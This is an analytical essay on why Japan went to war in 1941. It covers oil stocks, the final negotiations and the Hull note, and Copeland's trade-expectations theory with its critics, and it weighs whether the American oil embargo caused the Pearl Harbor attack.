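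Waiting had more support among the leaders than the final vote suggests. One of the three plans the Tojo cabinet considered was to keep negotiating and to wait patiently even if the talks failed. The ministries that studied foreign relations concluded that war in March 1942 would suit Japan better than war in December 1941, because the Soviet Union would be weaker and Britain busier elsewhere.

The general staffs disagreed. *Conclusions Reached After Study* records their estimates that the army garrisons of the Philippines and Malaya were growing by about 4,000 men a month and that Allied air strength in the region had risen by a little over 10% in two months. Eleven new air bases were due early in the new year. Nagano (1941) had already said at the September conference, in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, that by the second half of 1942 American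 preparations would make it difficult for Japan to resist. On 5 November Suzuki told the Emperor that without a decision for war, Japan would lose its power to defend itself after the following autumn and would have to yield.

Japan's leaders also considered attacking only the Dutch, or only the Dutch and British. In August the staffs compared four routes to the oil. They rejected attacking the Indies first because it would leave American and British bases behind the invasion force. The army preferred to start in Malaya and leave the Philippines until last, hoping to delay American entry. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines could then cut Japan's supply line at any time. The two services settled on attacking Malaya and the Philippines at the same time.

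In October Japan's leaders reconsidered whether they could keep the United States out of the war and decided they could not. They reasoned that the United States needed Southeast Asia's rubber and tin, wanted to protect the Philippines and would lose influence in China if it stayed out. They also thought that the American public would support a war in the Pacific more readily than one in Europe, and that if the United States entered later, it would choose when.

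Roosevelt had given no clear public promise to defend the European colonies, so this was an inference, which Russett thinks was correct. In November Roosevelt's cabinet agreed unanimously that the country would support war if Japan attacked Malaya or the Indies, and in early December he promised Britain armed support. But he still had to persuade Congress and was unsure he could. Japan's leaders judged the American government well but gave too little weight to its difficulty in winning support for war at home, which the attack on Pearl Harbor removed.

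The remaining option was war with all three powers, and the military could at least forecast its opening phase. On 5 November the army's chief of staff estimated that Japan would conquer the Philippines within 53 days, Malaya within 100 and the Dutch East Indies within 150. Nagano put American naval strength at 10 to Japan's 7.5, but only 60% of the American strength was in the Pacific, which gave Japan a local advantage of 7.5 to 6.

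No one had an equivalent plan for ending the war. Nagano had told the September conference that Japan could neither conquer the enemy nor break the enemy's will to fight. He expected the Americans to use their superior industry and resources to keep fighting even if Japan won a great naval battle. After the first stage, he said, the outcome would depend on Japan's total strength and on what happened in the rest of the world.

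### The last offers and the Hull note

The cabinet chose a plan that combined negotiation and preparation for war, and the Imperial Conference of 5 November approved it. If talks succeeded before 1 December, Japan would call off the attack. Otherwise it would fight in early December. This deadline was about two months later than the original one, so the timetable was less rigid than the chiefs of staff had claimed in September. But each extension used up oil and made the next one harder to get.

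Nomura had two proposals. Plan A, which he presented on 7 November, was for a general settlement. Japan would leave most of China within two years of a peace there, but would keep troops in parts of the north, in Mongolia and on Hainan for a "necessary period". The United States never accepted it. Plan B, which he presented on 20 November, would have put off the question of China. Neither country would advance into Southeast Asia or the South Pacific, apart from the Japanese forces already in Indochina. The United States would restore trade, supply oil, help Japan obtain goods from the Dutch East Indies and do nothing to hinder peace between Japan and China. In return, Japan could move its troops from southern to northern Indochina.

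Hull thought that Plan B would oblige the United States to abandon China, but on 22 November he told Nomura and a second envoy, Saburo Kurusu, that the United States might gradually restore trade if Japan followed a peaceful policy. He was consulting the British, Dutch, Chinese and Australian representatives about his own draft of a three-month interim deal. Japan would leave southern Indochina and keep no more than 25,000 troops in the north, and the United States would relax the freeze and sell Japan some oil each month for civilian use.

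Hull never presented the draft. Chiang's government objected strongly, Churchill worried that it did too little for China, and reports came in that Japanese troopships were moving south. Hull later told the ambassadors that the American public would not accept selling gasoline to Japan while it was reinforcing Indochina.

Japan probably would not have accepted the draft. On 24 November Tokyo told Nomura that any agreement had to end American aid to Chiang, provide supplies from the Dutch East Indies and lift the embargo on gasoline. Two days later it asked him to secure 4 million tons of oil a year from the United States alone. Japan had imported about 5 million tons from all countries in 1940. A monthly ration for civilian use would have slowed the fall in Japan's oil stocks but would not have rebuilt the navy's reserves.

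Time was probably the greater difficulty. A three-month truce would have lasted until about the end of February, and the staffs had concluded that a delay until March would make an offensive impossible. Washington saw the truce as a modest pause, but if it had ended without a lasting settlement, Japan would have been left with less oil and no workable plan of attack.

On 26 November Hull gave the Japanese ambassadors a broader statement of American terms, now known as the Hull note. It called for Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina, to support no Chinese government but Chiang's, and in effect to set aside its alliance with Germany. In return the United States offered to negotiate a trade agreement and lift the freeze. Hull told the ambassadors that the note was only a proposal and that he did not insist on immediate withdrawal. The Japanese government treated it as final, and a Liaison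 Conference concluded on 27 November that war was inevitable.

Japan's leaders were not sure what the note required. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, written by former officers, interprets the demand for withdrawal from China as including Manchuria. On 1 December Hara asked Togo whether it did. Togo answered that the United States had recognised Manchuria in April, that nobody had discussed the matter since, and that he believed the demand included Manchuria but was not sure. The government voted for war without seriously trying to find out whether Japan would have to leave Manchuria, which it had held for ten years.

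Hull's note ended the talks, but Japan had already decided on 5 November to fight if it had no agreement by the deadline. Its carriers sailed for Hawaii on the day Hull handed the note over. Tojo said on 1 December that Japan would still stop the operation if the United States accepted its demands. An offer of oil in the last week of November might have delayed the attack, but it would have had to be much larger than the one Hull dropped.

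### Calculated gamble or wishful thinking

Some scholars see the decision as a gamble by leaders who had only bad choices. A group of officials reached it over several months, reopened it in October and kept looking for a way out. Russett argues that it was neither an impulse nor the work of one unstable man. The officials knew Japan could lose. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the Pearl Harbor attack, promised victories for six months to a year but had "no confidence in our ultimate victory" if the war went on for two or three years. Scott Sagan and T. V. Paul also treat the attack as a calculated choice. Paul points out that a weaker state may start a war if it hopes to make limited gains quickly and then hold them until its opponent tires.

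Much of the record fits this reading. The leaders compared alternatives, counted their oil and set out Japan's weaknesses in front of the Emperor. If the army would never leave China, and Japan would have to yield within a year or so anyway, even a small chance of success could be worth taking.

The gamble's weak point was the hope that the United States would stop fighting. Russett concedes that the Japanese never examined what would make the United States settle, or how Pearl Harbor would affect its will to fight, and that they relied vaguely on American "softness". Secrecy made this worse, because the planners officially told only two ministers, those for the army and navy, about the Pearl Harbor operation. Togo, the minister responsible for judging how the Americans would react, may have approved the war without knowing how it would begin.

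Even the most careful-looking calculations were optimistic. The October study predicted that Germany would defeat the Soviet Union and soon seize the Caucasus oilfields. The Planning Board thought Japan could replace the ships it lost, but by the end of the second year Japan was losing ships faster than it could build them. Nomura, however, cabled on 13 November that the United States thought Germany was weakening, and he advised Tokyo to wait a month or two until the course of the world war was clearer. The Soviet army began its counter-offensive outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor. Japan acted before its margin of oil disappeared, and so committed itself just before it could learn that its most important assumption about Germany was wrong.

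Other scholars attribute such errors to Japanese politics and psychology. Jack Snyder emphasises bargains that gave the army and navy each its own programme of expansion and left the country with more enemies than it could fight. The compromise over the invasion routes is a small example. Jeffrey Taliaferro argues that leaders take greater risks to avoid losing what they regard as theirs than to gain something new, which fits Hara's fear of losing everything won since 1894. The pride and ambition that Record emphasises help to explain why withdrawal seemed worse than a war that most leaders doubted they could win.

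These explanations partly concern different decisions. The calculated-gamble reading explains the timing well, because once Japan's leaders had ruled out leaving China, their figures on oil and American reinforcements made December a fairly logical choice over March. It is much weaker on why they ruled out leaving China, since withdrawal would have left Japan with its home islands, Korea, Taiwan and perhaps Manchuria, while in defeat it could lose its whole empire. The army's power and the leaders' fear of loss and humiliation explain that refusal better. At the final conference Hara said that a long war would be extremely difficult, then consented because he saw no alternative.

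## What does trade-expectations theory claim, and how well is it supported?

By December 1941 Japan's leaders no longer believed they could buy the oil they needed, and they went to war to take it. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, has built a general theory of war on such expectations about trade. He argues that a state that depends heavily on trade will usually keep the peace while it expects trade to stay open, and may attack once it expects to lose that trade. He set out the theory in a journal article, *Economic Interdependence and War* (Copeland, 1996), and tested it in a 2015 book with the same title.

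### Two older views of trade and war

Liberal theorists of international relations think trade ties make war less likely. Richard Cobden popularized the argument in the 1850s, Norman Angell restated it just before the First World War, and Richard Rosecrance updated it in 1986. Trade gives a state access to other countries' resources without conquest, so the more it depends on trade, the more it would lose by fighting. When wars happen anyway, liberals tend to blame leaders who misjudge what they would lose, or domestic pressures such as nationalism and fear of revolution.

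Realists point out that no world government can enforce a trade deal, so a state that imports its oil may lose its supply in a crisis, when it needs oil most. Kenneth Waltz argued that states therefore try either to control what they depend on or to reduce their dependence. John Mearsheimer added that they may try to extend political control to the source of supply. Liberals expect the more dependent of two trading partners to be less likely to start a war, while realists expect it to be more likely.

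Copeland points out that neither the liberal nor the realist view fits both world wars. Trade among the European powers reached record levels before 1914, which liberals would expect to keep the peace. But trade had been high for thirty years by then, so realists cannot explain why war came when it did. In the 1930s world trade shrank and tension rose, as liberals would expect. Yet Germany and Japan, the two most aggressive states, also relied most on imported raw materials. That seems to favour the realists, except that both countries had been even more dependent in the 1920s, when the world was mostly at peace. Liberals and realists both based their predictions on the current level of trade, but a high level had accompanied peace in one decade and war in another.

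### What a state stands to lose

Liberals usually measure a state's dependence only by the gains from trade it would give up in a cutoff. Copeland adds the cost of adjusting afterward. A country that has built its factories, ships and power stations around imported oil is worse off without it than a country that never used it. Rosecrance had argued that relying on foreigners for energy was not very different from relying on them for fashions, because a cutoff would only reduce consumer choice, but the Japanese navy stood to lose more than that in 1941.

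Copeland's example is a state whose economy produces 100 units without trade. Open trade raises output to 110, but the state has to specialise to get the extra ten units, so output falls to 85 if its partner then stops trading. The state's dependence is 25 units, which is the ten it gained from trade plus the fifteen by which output would fall below the original 100. Copeland later gave figures for the partner too, in an exchange with three reviewers, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). The partner gains seven units from trade and would fall to 95 if trade stopped, so its dependence is 12. Copeland concentrates on the more dependent state because a change in trade matters more to it.

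Dependence measures how much is at stake. To choose between peace and war, a state must also judge how likely trade is to stay open. To illustrate this, we extend Copeland's numbers with a calculation of our own.

Let *p* be the probability that trade stays open. Peace is then worth 110*p* + 85(1 − *p*) = 85 + 25*p*. Suppose that an attack is worth 95, after averaging over victory and defeat and subtracting the losses from the fighting and from the trade it would end. Attack looks better when 85 + 25*p* is less than 95, or when *p* is below 0.4. A state that is 80% sure of its supplier values peace at 105, which is more than it expects from an attack. If its confidence drops to 20%, peace is worth 90 and attack is the better choice.

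The attack in this example leaves the state poorer than it is today and poorer than if it had never traded. The state attacks because it expects peace to be even worse. Copeland likewise writes that a state may choose an unprofitable war as the lesser of two evils.

The states in the table below all have a total of 25, so they are equally dependent by Copeland's definition. An attack is also worth 95 to each of them, but they would behave quite differently.

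| State | Output with trade | Output after a cutoff | Dependence | Attack looks better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland's example | 110 | 85 | 25 | *p* is below 0.4 |
| Large gains, easy adjustment | 120 | 95 | 25 | never |
| Small gains, hard adjustment | 105 | 80 | 25 | *p* is below 0.6 |

The danger of war depends more on how badly off a cutoff would leave a state than on the combined size of its gains from trade and its losses from a cutoff. A state that gains little from trade but would collapse after a cutoff may attack even while it thinks trade will probably continue. A state that gains a lot but could manage without trade has no reason to attack, however pessimistic it becomes.

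### How expectations turn sour

A state cannot infer *p* from its current trade alone. Copeland argues that German leaders before 1914 expected to lose access to markets and raw materials even though trade was high. In the early 1970s and the late 1980s, the Soviet Union traded little with the United States but had reason to expect much more, and he thinks this encouraged it to cooperate.

What a dependent state expects depends largely on whether its partner seems willing and able to keep trading. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, and Hu Ran's Chinese-language review *Trade Expectations and the Prospect of Great-Power Conflict* (2021) both summarise six developments that Copeland thinks can change this:

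- The partner fears that the dependent state has designs on another great power.
- Unrest in a small state leads the partner to intervene there.
- Another great power threatens a small state, and the partner feels forced to respond.
- The partner becomes afraid of the dependent state's economic growth.
- The partner runs short of its own raw materials and has to compete for supplies elsewhere.
- The partner's legislature obstructs its government's trade policy.

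The dependent state can do little about most of these. Copeland's example of the last is the United States between 1972 and 1974, when struggles in Congress undermined Soviet hopes of more trade and, in his view, helped restart the Cold War. He applies the first to 1941 because he believes Roosevelt withheld oil to stop Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

The dependent state can make matters worse by trying to protect itself. If it sends troops or warships to secure its supplies, its partner may see this as aggression and restrict trade. The restrictions seem to confirm the state's fears, so it takes further military steps, and its partner restricts trade more. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. One occurred in the summer of 1941, when the United States responded to Japan's move into southern Indochina by cutting off its oil exports to Japan.

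Leaders who understand the spiral have a reason to avoid starting one. The dependent state can behave moderately to keep its supplies, and its partner can keep trading to show that it is reliable. Copeland uses this to explain why great powers often trade peacefully for decades. According to Hu, Copeland thinks war is most likely when leaders are pessimistic about trade and believe that nothing they do will change the cause of their pessimism.

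### The forty case periods

To test the theory, Copeland examined the main crises and wars among great powers from 1790 to 1991. He divided them into 40 "case periods", each including the years of rising tension before the crisis. He started a new period when the great powers' behaviour changed sharply, when the dispute moved to another region, or when events were largely independent of earlier ones. The wars of 1803 to 1815 form a single period because he traces them all to Napoleon's ambition to dominate Europe. The Cold War makes up eleven periods, including two in which tension fell.

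For each period, Copeland used documents and historians' work to judge what was at stake, which causes were primary or secondary, and how much economic ties mattered. He concluded that economic ties played an important part in 30 of the 40 periods. For those 30, he asked which theory explained the leaders' decisions. One period could count for more than one theory, so the percentages add up to more than 100. "Economic realism" is his name for the realist view described above.

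| Theory | Periods that support it | Share of the 30 | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade expectations | 26 | 86.7% | 65% |
| Economic realism | 11 | 36.7% | 27.5% |
| Liberalism | 3 | 10% | 7.5% |

The figure of 86.7% therefore leaves out the ten periods in which Copeland found that trade had not driven events. When Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer in the roundtable, quoted it as a share of all the cases, Copeland corrected it to 65%. The 65% includes periods that the theory explains only in part. By Hu's count, trade expectations provide a strong explanation on their own in 14 of the 40 periods (35%).

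The coding was also loose. Copeland defines dependence numerically, but he did not estimate *p* or the value of trade for any period. He described leaders as optimistic or pessimistic, and Hu objects that he never said how pessimistic they had to be before the theory predicted a conflict. Copeland argues that nobody surveyed past leaders about their expectations, so researchers have to rely on what they said at the time. That is reasonable, but it means the coding depends heavily on the judgement of Copeland, who also devised the theory.

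Fordham complains that some verdicts rest on a few sentences, and that the book never defines a great power. China counts as one in its wars with Japan but not in the Korean War. Copeland replies that he deliberately kept the ten non-commercial periods short, and accepted the historians' view where they agreed on domestic causes. He offers to drop the two Sino-Japanese wars, since neither supports his theory and the share of cases that do would rise (to 26 of 38, or 68%). He attributes the war of 1937 to the domestic causes that liberals emphasise. That war led the United States to restrict its exports to Japan, so even if trade expectations explain the attack of 1941, something else explains how Japan came to face an embargo.

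Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, challenges Copeland's reading of several important cases. Copeland says that German leaders before 1914 had good reason to think others were preparing to cut them off, or had already begun to. According to Hu, Snyder argues that Britain was not restricting trade with Germany, but was its largest trading partner, and that Germany's trade surplus with Britain was growing. If Snyder is right, German leaders' pessimism came more from Germany's own provocations and domestic politics than from its suppliers' actions. Snyder also finds no evidence that Russia expected enough from trade in Manchuria and Korea to justify its 1904 war with Japan. These doubts are serious because Copeland counts both that war and the First World War among his 26 successes.

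### The missing years of peace

Almost every period in the test contains a crisis or a war. Fordham points out that this leaves out great powers that had little conflict, such as Britain and the United States after their quarrel over the Venezuelan border in 1895–96. If trade helped keep the peace between them, the test could not detect it. Morelli and Sonno make the same criticism, as does Erik Gartzke's *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War* (2017), which adds that trade may work earlier, by preventing states from becoming rivals at all. Copeland justified his method as a way to study rare events, but Gartzke says that peace is not rare.

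Copeland replies that he also studied the years before each crisis, so he could see whether the risk of war rose and fell with trade expectations. He says he wanted to find out how often trade is involved when great powers move towards a crisis or end a long rivalry. He also chose an era that he thought favoured liberalism, and included some marginal cases that did not support his theory. In the roundtable he did not address the example of Britain and the United States.

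This is a fair defence of a narrower claim. The 40 periods suggest that when trade plays a part in a great-power crisis, fear of losing it is often one of the reasons. To show that such fear makes war more likely, Copeland would also need to know how often equally pessimistic leaders kept the peace.

Statistical studies can include peaceful years, but they don't measure expectations directly, and their results conflict. *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri 1996) found that extensive trade ties made military disputes more likely but had no effect on wars. John Oneal and Bruce Russett used a different measure of dependence and found that trade reduced conflict.

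Morelli and Sonno tried to test Copeland's idea more directly. They measured trade between two neighbouring countries as a share of their total imports, and found that pairs with a higher share had fewer military disputes. They then split the pairs by how unequally the two countries relied on foreign inputs for their exports. More trade with each other still went with fewer disputes when the difference was small, but the link was no longer statistically significant when it was large. In the more unequal group, disputes were much more common when only one of the two countries had oil and the oil lay near the border.

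They present this as preliminary support for Copeland's view that vulnerability can cancel the peaceful effects of trade, but the support is weaker than it looks. A rough comparison of their standard errors suggests that the effect of oil near the border differs between the two groups, but the effect of trade may not. Their data also measure how unequal two countries are, not what they expect from future trade, and a vulnerable country may be quite confident that its supplier will keep selling.

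Cause and effect could also run the other way, with a state losing trade because a conflict is already under way. Gartzke notes that states which are likely to fight tend to trade less, and that the United States worked to keep its own merchants and others from trading with the Soviet Union. Japan's expectations of American trade likewise collapsed after it had invaded China and moved into Indochina. Copeland's spiral allows for this, but it also makes it harder to say how much the expectations contributed on their own.

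### Is it a liberal theory after all?

Fordham thinks Copeland has improved a liberal argument without admitting it. Liberals say that trade prevents war because war would destroy the trade. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost of fighting. Liberals often use current trade to measure it, but only as a proxy for the future trade a state would lose. Gartzke agrees that the argument was always about the future, since a state cannot avoid losses it has already suffered.

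Copeland replies that liberals count what a state gains from trade, ten units in his example, but overlook the fifteen it would lose in adjusting to a cutoff. He also assumes that leaders care about their country's long-term security rather than its prosperity. He rejects current trade as a substitute for expected future trade, because trade may be high when leaders expect to lose it, or low when they expect it to grow.

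Fordham has a good case on the definition. If a liberal compares a state's position with open trade to its position after a cutoff, the difference is 25, the same as Copeland's figure. But as well as raising the cost of war, the adjustment costs can make peace without trade so bad that war looks attractive by comparison, which few liberals had considered. The prediction is the same whether we call the result liberal or realist. Gartzke's own research raises a more practical doubt about the peaceful half of the theory. He finds that since the Second World War, trade between two countries has been large enough to substantially change the cost of a war between them in fewer than 4% of pairs.

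Copeland and Fordham disagree more deeply about domestic politics. Copeland claims that it is rarely the main force pushing a state into war, while Fordham answers that it determines who makes that choice. Japanese leaders may not have talked much about domestic pressure in 1941, but years of assassinations and other pressures had helped remove those who might have chosen differently. Copeland says that the leaders still held a range of opinions and that supporters of a deal with the United States prevailed through three rounds of talks. The conferences of that autumn support him on the range of opinion, but Japan refused to give up China more because of the army's power than because of any forecast about trade.

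Gartzke thinks the theory is really about beliefs, and that Copeland says too little about how leaders form them. If one government expects a cutoff where another would expect a quarrel and then a deal, the difference may lie in their politics or psychology. In that case, we can't explain the war without explaining why the government expected a cutoff.

### Why would the stronger partner trade at all?

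Richard Maass, another of the roundtable's reviewers, argues that Copeland's logic doesn't explain why a supplier that cares about security and can look ahead would trade with a dependent state in the first place. In Copeland's account, the dependent state usually gains more from trade, and the supplier accepts this because it gains the power to threaten a cutoff. But the dependent state grows stronger every year and becomes better able to resist the threat. To come out even, the supplier would sooner or later have to use that power to take the gains back.

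Copeland answers that refusing to trade also has drawbacks, because trade secures the dependent state's cooperation and may prevent a war. The dependent state may never catch up, since trade is only one source of its growth and it may face domestic problems. The partner also wants to be known as reliable, to avoid starting a spiral of hostility. His example is American trade with China between 1985 and 2010.

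This explains why trade begins, but the partner's reasons to keep trading are strongest while it is comfortably ahead, and they weaken as the other state catches up. Gartzke argues more generally that if both governments expect trade to make one of them relatively stronger, the other will dislike the prospect. Both can be content only if they expect different outcomes, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

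Fordham adds that war depends on the choices of two states. Citing the political scientist James Morrow, he argues that the less dependent state may use its position to demand concessions, and that this is essentially what the United States did to Japan. Copeland's focus on the dependent state can obscure the supplier's choices.

Copeland's next book, *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), gives the supplier more attention. According to the Air University Press review, it applies a broader version of the theory, which he calls dynamic realism, to 250 years of American foreign policy. States still take a softer line when they expect trade and investment to be strong. But they also consider whether continued trade will add to their own long-term economic power, as City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy* quotes him. This partly addresses Maass's point. The Independent Institute's reviewer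 considers the closing discussion of American policy towards China the most rewarding part of the book.

### Time, recovery and the case of Japan

Patrick Shea, the third reviewer in the roundtable, questions Copeland's assumption that leaders value benefits in the distant future as much as benefits today. Under that assumption, a cutoff expected in fifty years should worry them as much as one expected next spring. Copeland replies that a theory has to simplify, and that a historian can relax the assumption for leaders who were short-sighted. The assumption matters little for Japan, whose oil stocks forced it to plan in months, but much more for states that fear a slow loss of access, because the theory gives no way to tell whether they will act now or leave the problem to their successors.

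Shea also doubts that a cutoff does lasting harm. He argues that a state that has fallen to 85 can rebuild the industries it gave up and return to 100. Copeland answers that its rivals will keep growing while it recovers. If the recovery takes five years, they may have reached 115, 120 and 130, leaving the state at 100 the weakest of the four. He says Japan might have recovered in absolute terms from the 1941 loss of oil, but the United States and the Soviet Union would have overtaken it in regional military power.

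The reply is convincing for a state competing for its survival. But some of that gap might have opened even if trade had continued, and the example doesn't include the rivals' growth with continued trade. The break-even calculation above has the same limitation. A state that cares mainly about its rank might attack at a *p* higher than 0.4 if a cutoff would drop it several places, or only at a lower *p* if its rivals would suffer too.

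Shea's last objection is that if fear of losing trade leads to war, Japan should have attacked before the embargo, or even before world trade collapsed in the early 1930s. By the time of Pearl Harbor, in December 1941, it had no American oil left to lose. Copeland replies that Japan's trade expectations were good in the 1920s, when trade was recovering and nobody foresaw the Depression, and that states try diplomacy first because war is so destructive. Japan went through three rounds of talks in 1941 and turned decisively to war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relax the sanctions.

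Copeland has the stronger argument about timing. Before the freeze, Japan's government seems to have thought the chance of an American cutoff was no more than even. In the illustrative calculation, those odds would have been just enough to keep the peace. After the freeze, *p* became the probability that trade would resume, and it fell as Washington rejected successive proposals. Copeland puts the turning point a little late, since Japan had made its conditional decision for war on 5 November.

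But Shea also suggests that Japan would have gone to war with or without an embargo, and Copeland largely agrees. He thinks Japan was determined to attack either north or south, and would have used restored American oil to attack the Soviet Union. He says he set out to explain why Japan fought the United States instead. This is a large concession, because the calculation with *p* assumes that open trade only makes peace more valuable, whereas oil also makes it easier to fight someone else. If Copeland is right about Japan's plans, better trade expectations in 1941 would have changed whom Japan fought and when, but would not have prevented a war.

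## Did the embargo cause the war?

Japan would almost certainly not have attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 if American oil had kept arriving. It is much harder to say whether Japan would have fought the United States later or attacked another country. Russett writes that the Pearl Harbor attack would not have happened without the embargo. In *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013), a debate over Roosevelt's policy, the historian David Kaiser argues that the embargo did not raise the risk of war very much. The two scholars disagree less than it seems, because Russett is explaining the attack that took place, while Kaiser thinks Japan and the United States would have gone to war even without the embargo.

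### Would Japan have attacked the Soviet Union instead?

Copeland argues that Roosevelt kept the sanctions to prevent Japan from using restored oil to attack the Soviet Union, knowing that they would draw Japan south instead. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, he says that a Japanese attack would have forced the Soviet Union to split its forces just when it needed them against Germany, and that Hitler might then have come to dominate Eurasia.

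As Shea objected, war then comes either way. He thinks the United States would probably have mobilised against Japan if Japan had invaded the Soviet Union, so it might not even have stayed out of the war. Copeland answered that he set out to explain why Japan fought the United States in particular. That leaves the embargo with the smaller role of determining Japan's enemy.

Copeland's prediction of a northern war also looks too confident. Matsuoka wanted one, but according to Kaiser he lost office because he could not persuade his colleagues, and the army thought it too risky. On 28 August Konoye's government told Roosevelt that Japan would give up expansion to the north as well as the south. That promise may have been unreliable, but the army had already declined to attack in July, when Soviet forces were retreating. Harold Ickes, who favoured an embargo, expected Japan to invade Siberia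 only once Germany had smashed the Soviet army.

A lack of American oil may not have been what kept Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024) describes a 1937 British government study that found the war in China did not use much oil. A Siberian campaign would also have been mainly a land war. The embargo probably protected the Soviet Union by making it more urgent for Japan to seize the southern oilfields, rather than by depriving the Japanese army of fuel. If oil had kept arriving, Japan might well have gone on waiting for a Soviet collapse, which did not happen during the war.

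### A plan older than the embargo

Other historians think that Japan's search for self-sufficiency led to the war and that the embargo only determined when it began. The best known is Michael Barnhart, who wrote a history of Japan's preparations for total war. Okazaki and Okubo trace the search to army officers who had studied the First World War. One of them, Kanji Ishihara, spent 1923 and 1924 in Germany investigating its defeat and concluded that Japan had to be able to withstand a blockade. In 1931 he helped start the invasion of Manchuria, partly to secure its resources. By 1937 the army had a five-year plan under which Japan and Manchuria together would make almost eight times as many aircraft and five times as much pig iron.

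The war with China then used up resources the plan needed. It also led Western governments to restrict trade, which made Japan want more territory of its own. Okazaki and Okubo call this a self-reinforcing cycle of aggression and sanctions. The cycle had been running for about ten years when the freeze came.

Kaiser, who draws on Barnhart's work, writes that in early July 1941, about three weeks before the freeze, Japan decided to take over Southeast Asia, including the Dutch East Indies, whatever the risk of war. History News Network's *How FDR prepared for a war he thought might be inevitable* also dates the decision to July. On this view, the embargo could not have forced Japan south, because Japan had already decided to go.

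Marshall reaches a similar conclusion from the American side. He argues that the United States fought mainly to keep Southeast Asia's rubber, tin and other materials out of Japanese control, and that it was on the verge of war even before Pearl Harbor. If so, a Japanese invasion of Malaya or the Indies would have brought the United States into the war even without the oil embargo. Russett's account of 7 December offers some support for this. That morning, before the raid, the secretaries of state, war and the navy agreed that the country should fight if Britain did, and Roosevelt expected to address Congress the next day.

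Congress might have refused to go to war, though. Trachtenberg cites a poll from around August 1941 in which only 22% of Americans would have voted for war with Japan and 71% wanted to stay out.

The self-sufficiency argument explains why Japan wanted the Indies, but it explains less well why Japan would have gone to war for them in 1941 without an embargo. In its July policy, Japan accepted the risk of war on paper, but the step it actually approved was taking bases in southern Indochina, and Admiral Nagano still doubted that Japan could win. Russett adds that the navy might have been willing to abandon the China campaign, but could not let things go on as they were while its fuel ran down. The freeze gave the navy, which had the most doubts about fighting the United States, a reason to fight soon.

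Even if the embargo changed only the date of the attack, the date mattered. The German advance on Moscow had failed by early December, and Japan's military staffs thought that American preparations would make the war very difficult by the second half of 1942. If Japan had waited a year, it might never have attacked. But the United States would have continued to rearm without an embargo, so the Japanese navy would still have had one reason to strike early.

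### The leaders who might have conceded

The embargo led to war partly because no one in power in Tokyo could meet American demands. Fordham suggests that assassinations and other pressures had already removed the leaders who might have done so. He argues that the remaining leaders valued Japan's great-power status so highly that they accepted a war many of them expected to lose. He leaves it to specialists to judge how much this mattered.

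Okazaki and Okubo give some evidence for his point. In 1929 middle-ranking officers formed a study group called Issekikai, which wanted to prepare Japan's army, politics and economy for total war. Its members included Ishihara, Hideki Tojo and Teiichi Suzuki. By 1941 Tojo was prime minister and Suzuki was presenting the oil figures. But moderates were not the only victims of the violence. In 1935 a radical officer murdered Tetsuzan Nagata, one of the group's founders.

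Some evidence suggests that Japan was willing to accommodate the United States. On 21 June 1941 the United States demanded that Japan drop Matsuoka from the government, and he was out of office within a month. Trachtenberg takes this as a sign of how far Japan would go to accommodate American power, while Kaiser thinks Matsuoka fell because he had lost the argument over attacking the Soviet Union. Konoye later told Ambassador Grew that if he could meet Roosevelt, he would accept the American terms, whatever they were. Grew believed him and thought Washington had missed an excellent opportunity.

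Kaiser doubts that Konoye could have made such a deal, because he fell from power in October, when the army and the navy both thought he was already giving away too much. Grew and Kaiser may both be right, since Konoye could have been sincere but unable to make the army leave China. This supports Fordham. The same embargo might have produced a withdrawal if Japan's civilian leaders had controlled its army.

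### The "back door to war"

Since the 1940s some historians have accused Roosevelt of using Japan as a back door into the war in Europe. In the extreme version, he knew the attack on Pearl Harbor was coming and let it happen. Trachtenberg calls this absurd and baseless. Robert Butow, writing in the National Archives' Prologue Magazine, also rejected the broader claim and complained that its supporters gloss over the complexities of the record.

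Trachtenberg defends a narrower version, that Roosevelt knowingly steered the United States toward conflict with Japan because he wanted to fight Germany and the public would not let him do so directly. Schuessler (2010) had likewise argued in *The Deception Dividend* that by the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt welcomed entry into the war and tried to manufacture events to bring it about.

Trachtenberg asks why Roosevelt accepted an oil embargo a month after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Roosevelt had said repeatedly that an embargo would mean war in the Pacific, and a second war would take forces away from the fight against Germany. His government also insisted that Japan leave China, though Welles said privately in November that he could not believe Japan would do so completely. At least one cabinet member, Ickes, had suggested the back door in writing, telling Roosevelt on 23 June that an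 oil embargo might make it "not only possible but easy" to get into the war.

Trachtenberg also cites remarks made after the attack. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins wrote on the evening of Pearl Harbor that Japan had given them an opportunity. In 1943 Roosevelt told Stalin he doubted that he could have sent any troops to Europe without the Japanese attack. But these remarks only show that the attack was useful to Roosevelt.

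Dan Reiter, a political scientist, argues that Roosevelt was trying to deter and contain Japan. His best evidence is a British report of 15 July, which shows that Roosevelt recognised the risk that an embargo would push Japan into the Indies but thought it was not very great. Roosevelt said that Japan had a year's supply of oil, was busy in China and had to guard against the Soviet Union. In August he told Churchill that the sanctions were "bearing fruit". Reiter adds that the American public regarded the sanctions as a full embargo from the start and approved of them, so Roosevelt was hardly deceiving anyone.

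Neither scholar's quotations settle the matter, because Roosevelt was inconsistent. Three days after that British report, he told his cabinet that a complete embargo would lead to war. He seems more likely to have been unsure of the risk than to have had a settled plan.

Kaiser has a simpler answer to Trachtenberg's puzzle. Under the Tripartite Pact, Japan had promised to fight if the United States attacked Germany, and decoded messages convinced Washington that Japan meant to keep the promise. Roosevelt expected to be at war with Germany within about a year, and therefore with Japan too, so he could accept a higher risk of a Pacific war without wanting one.

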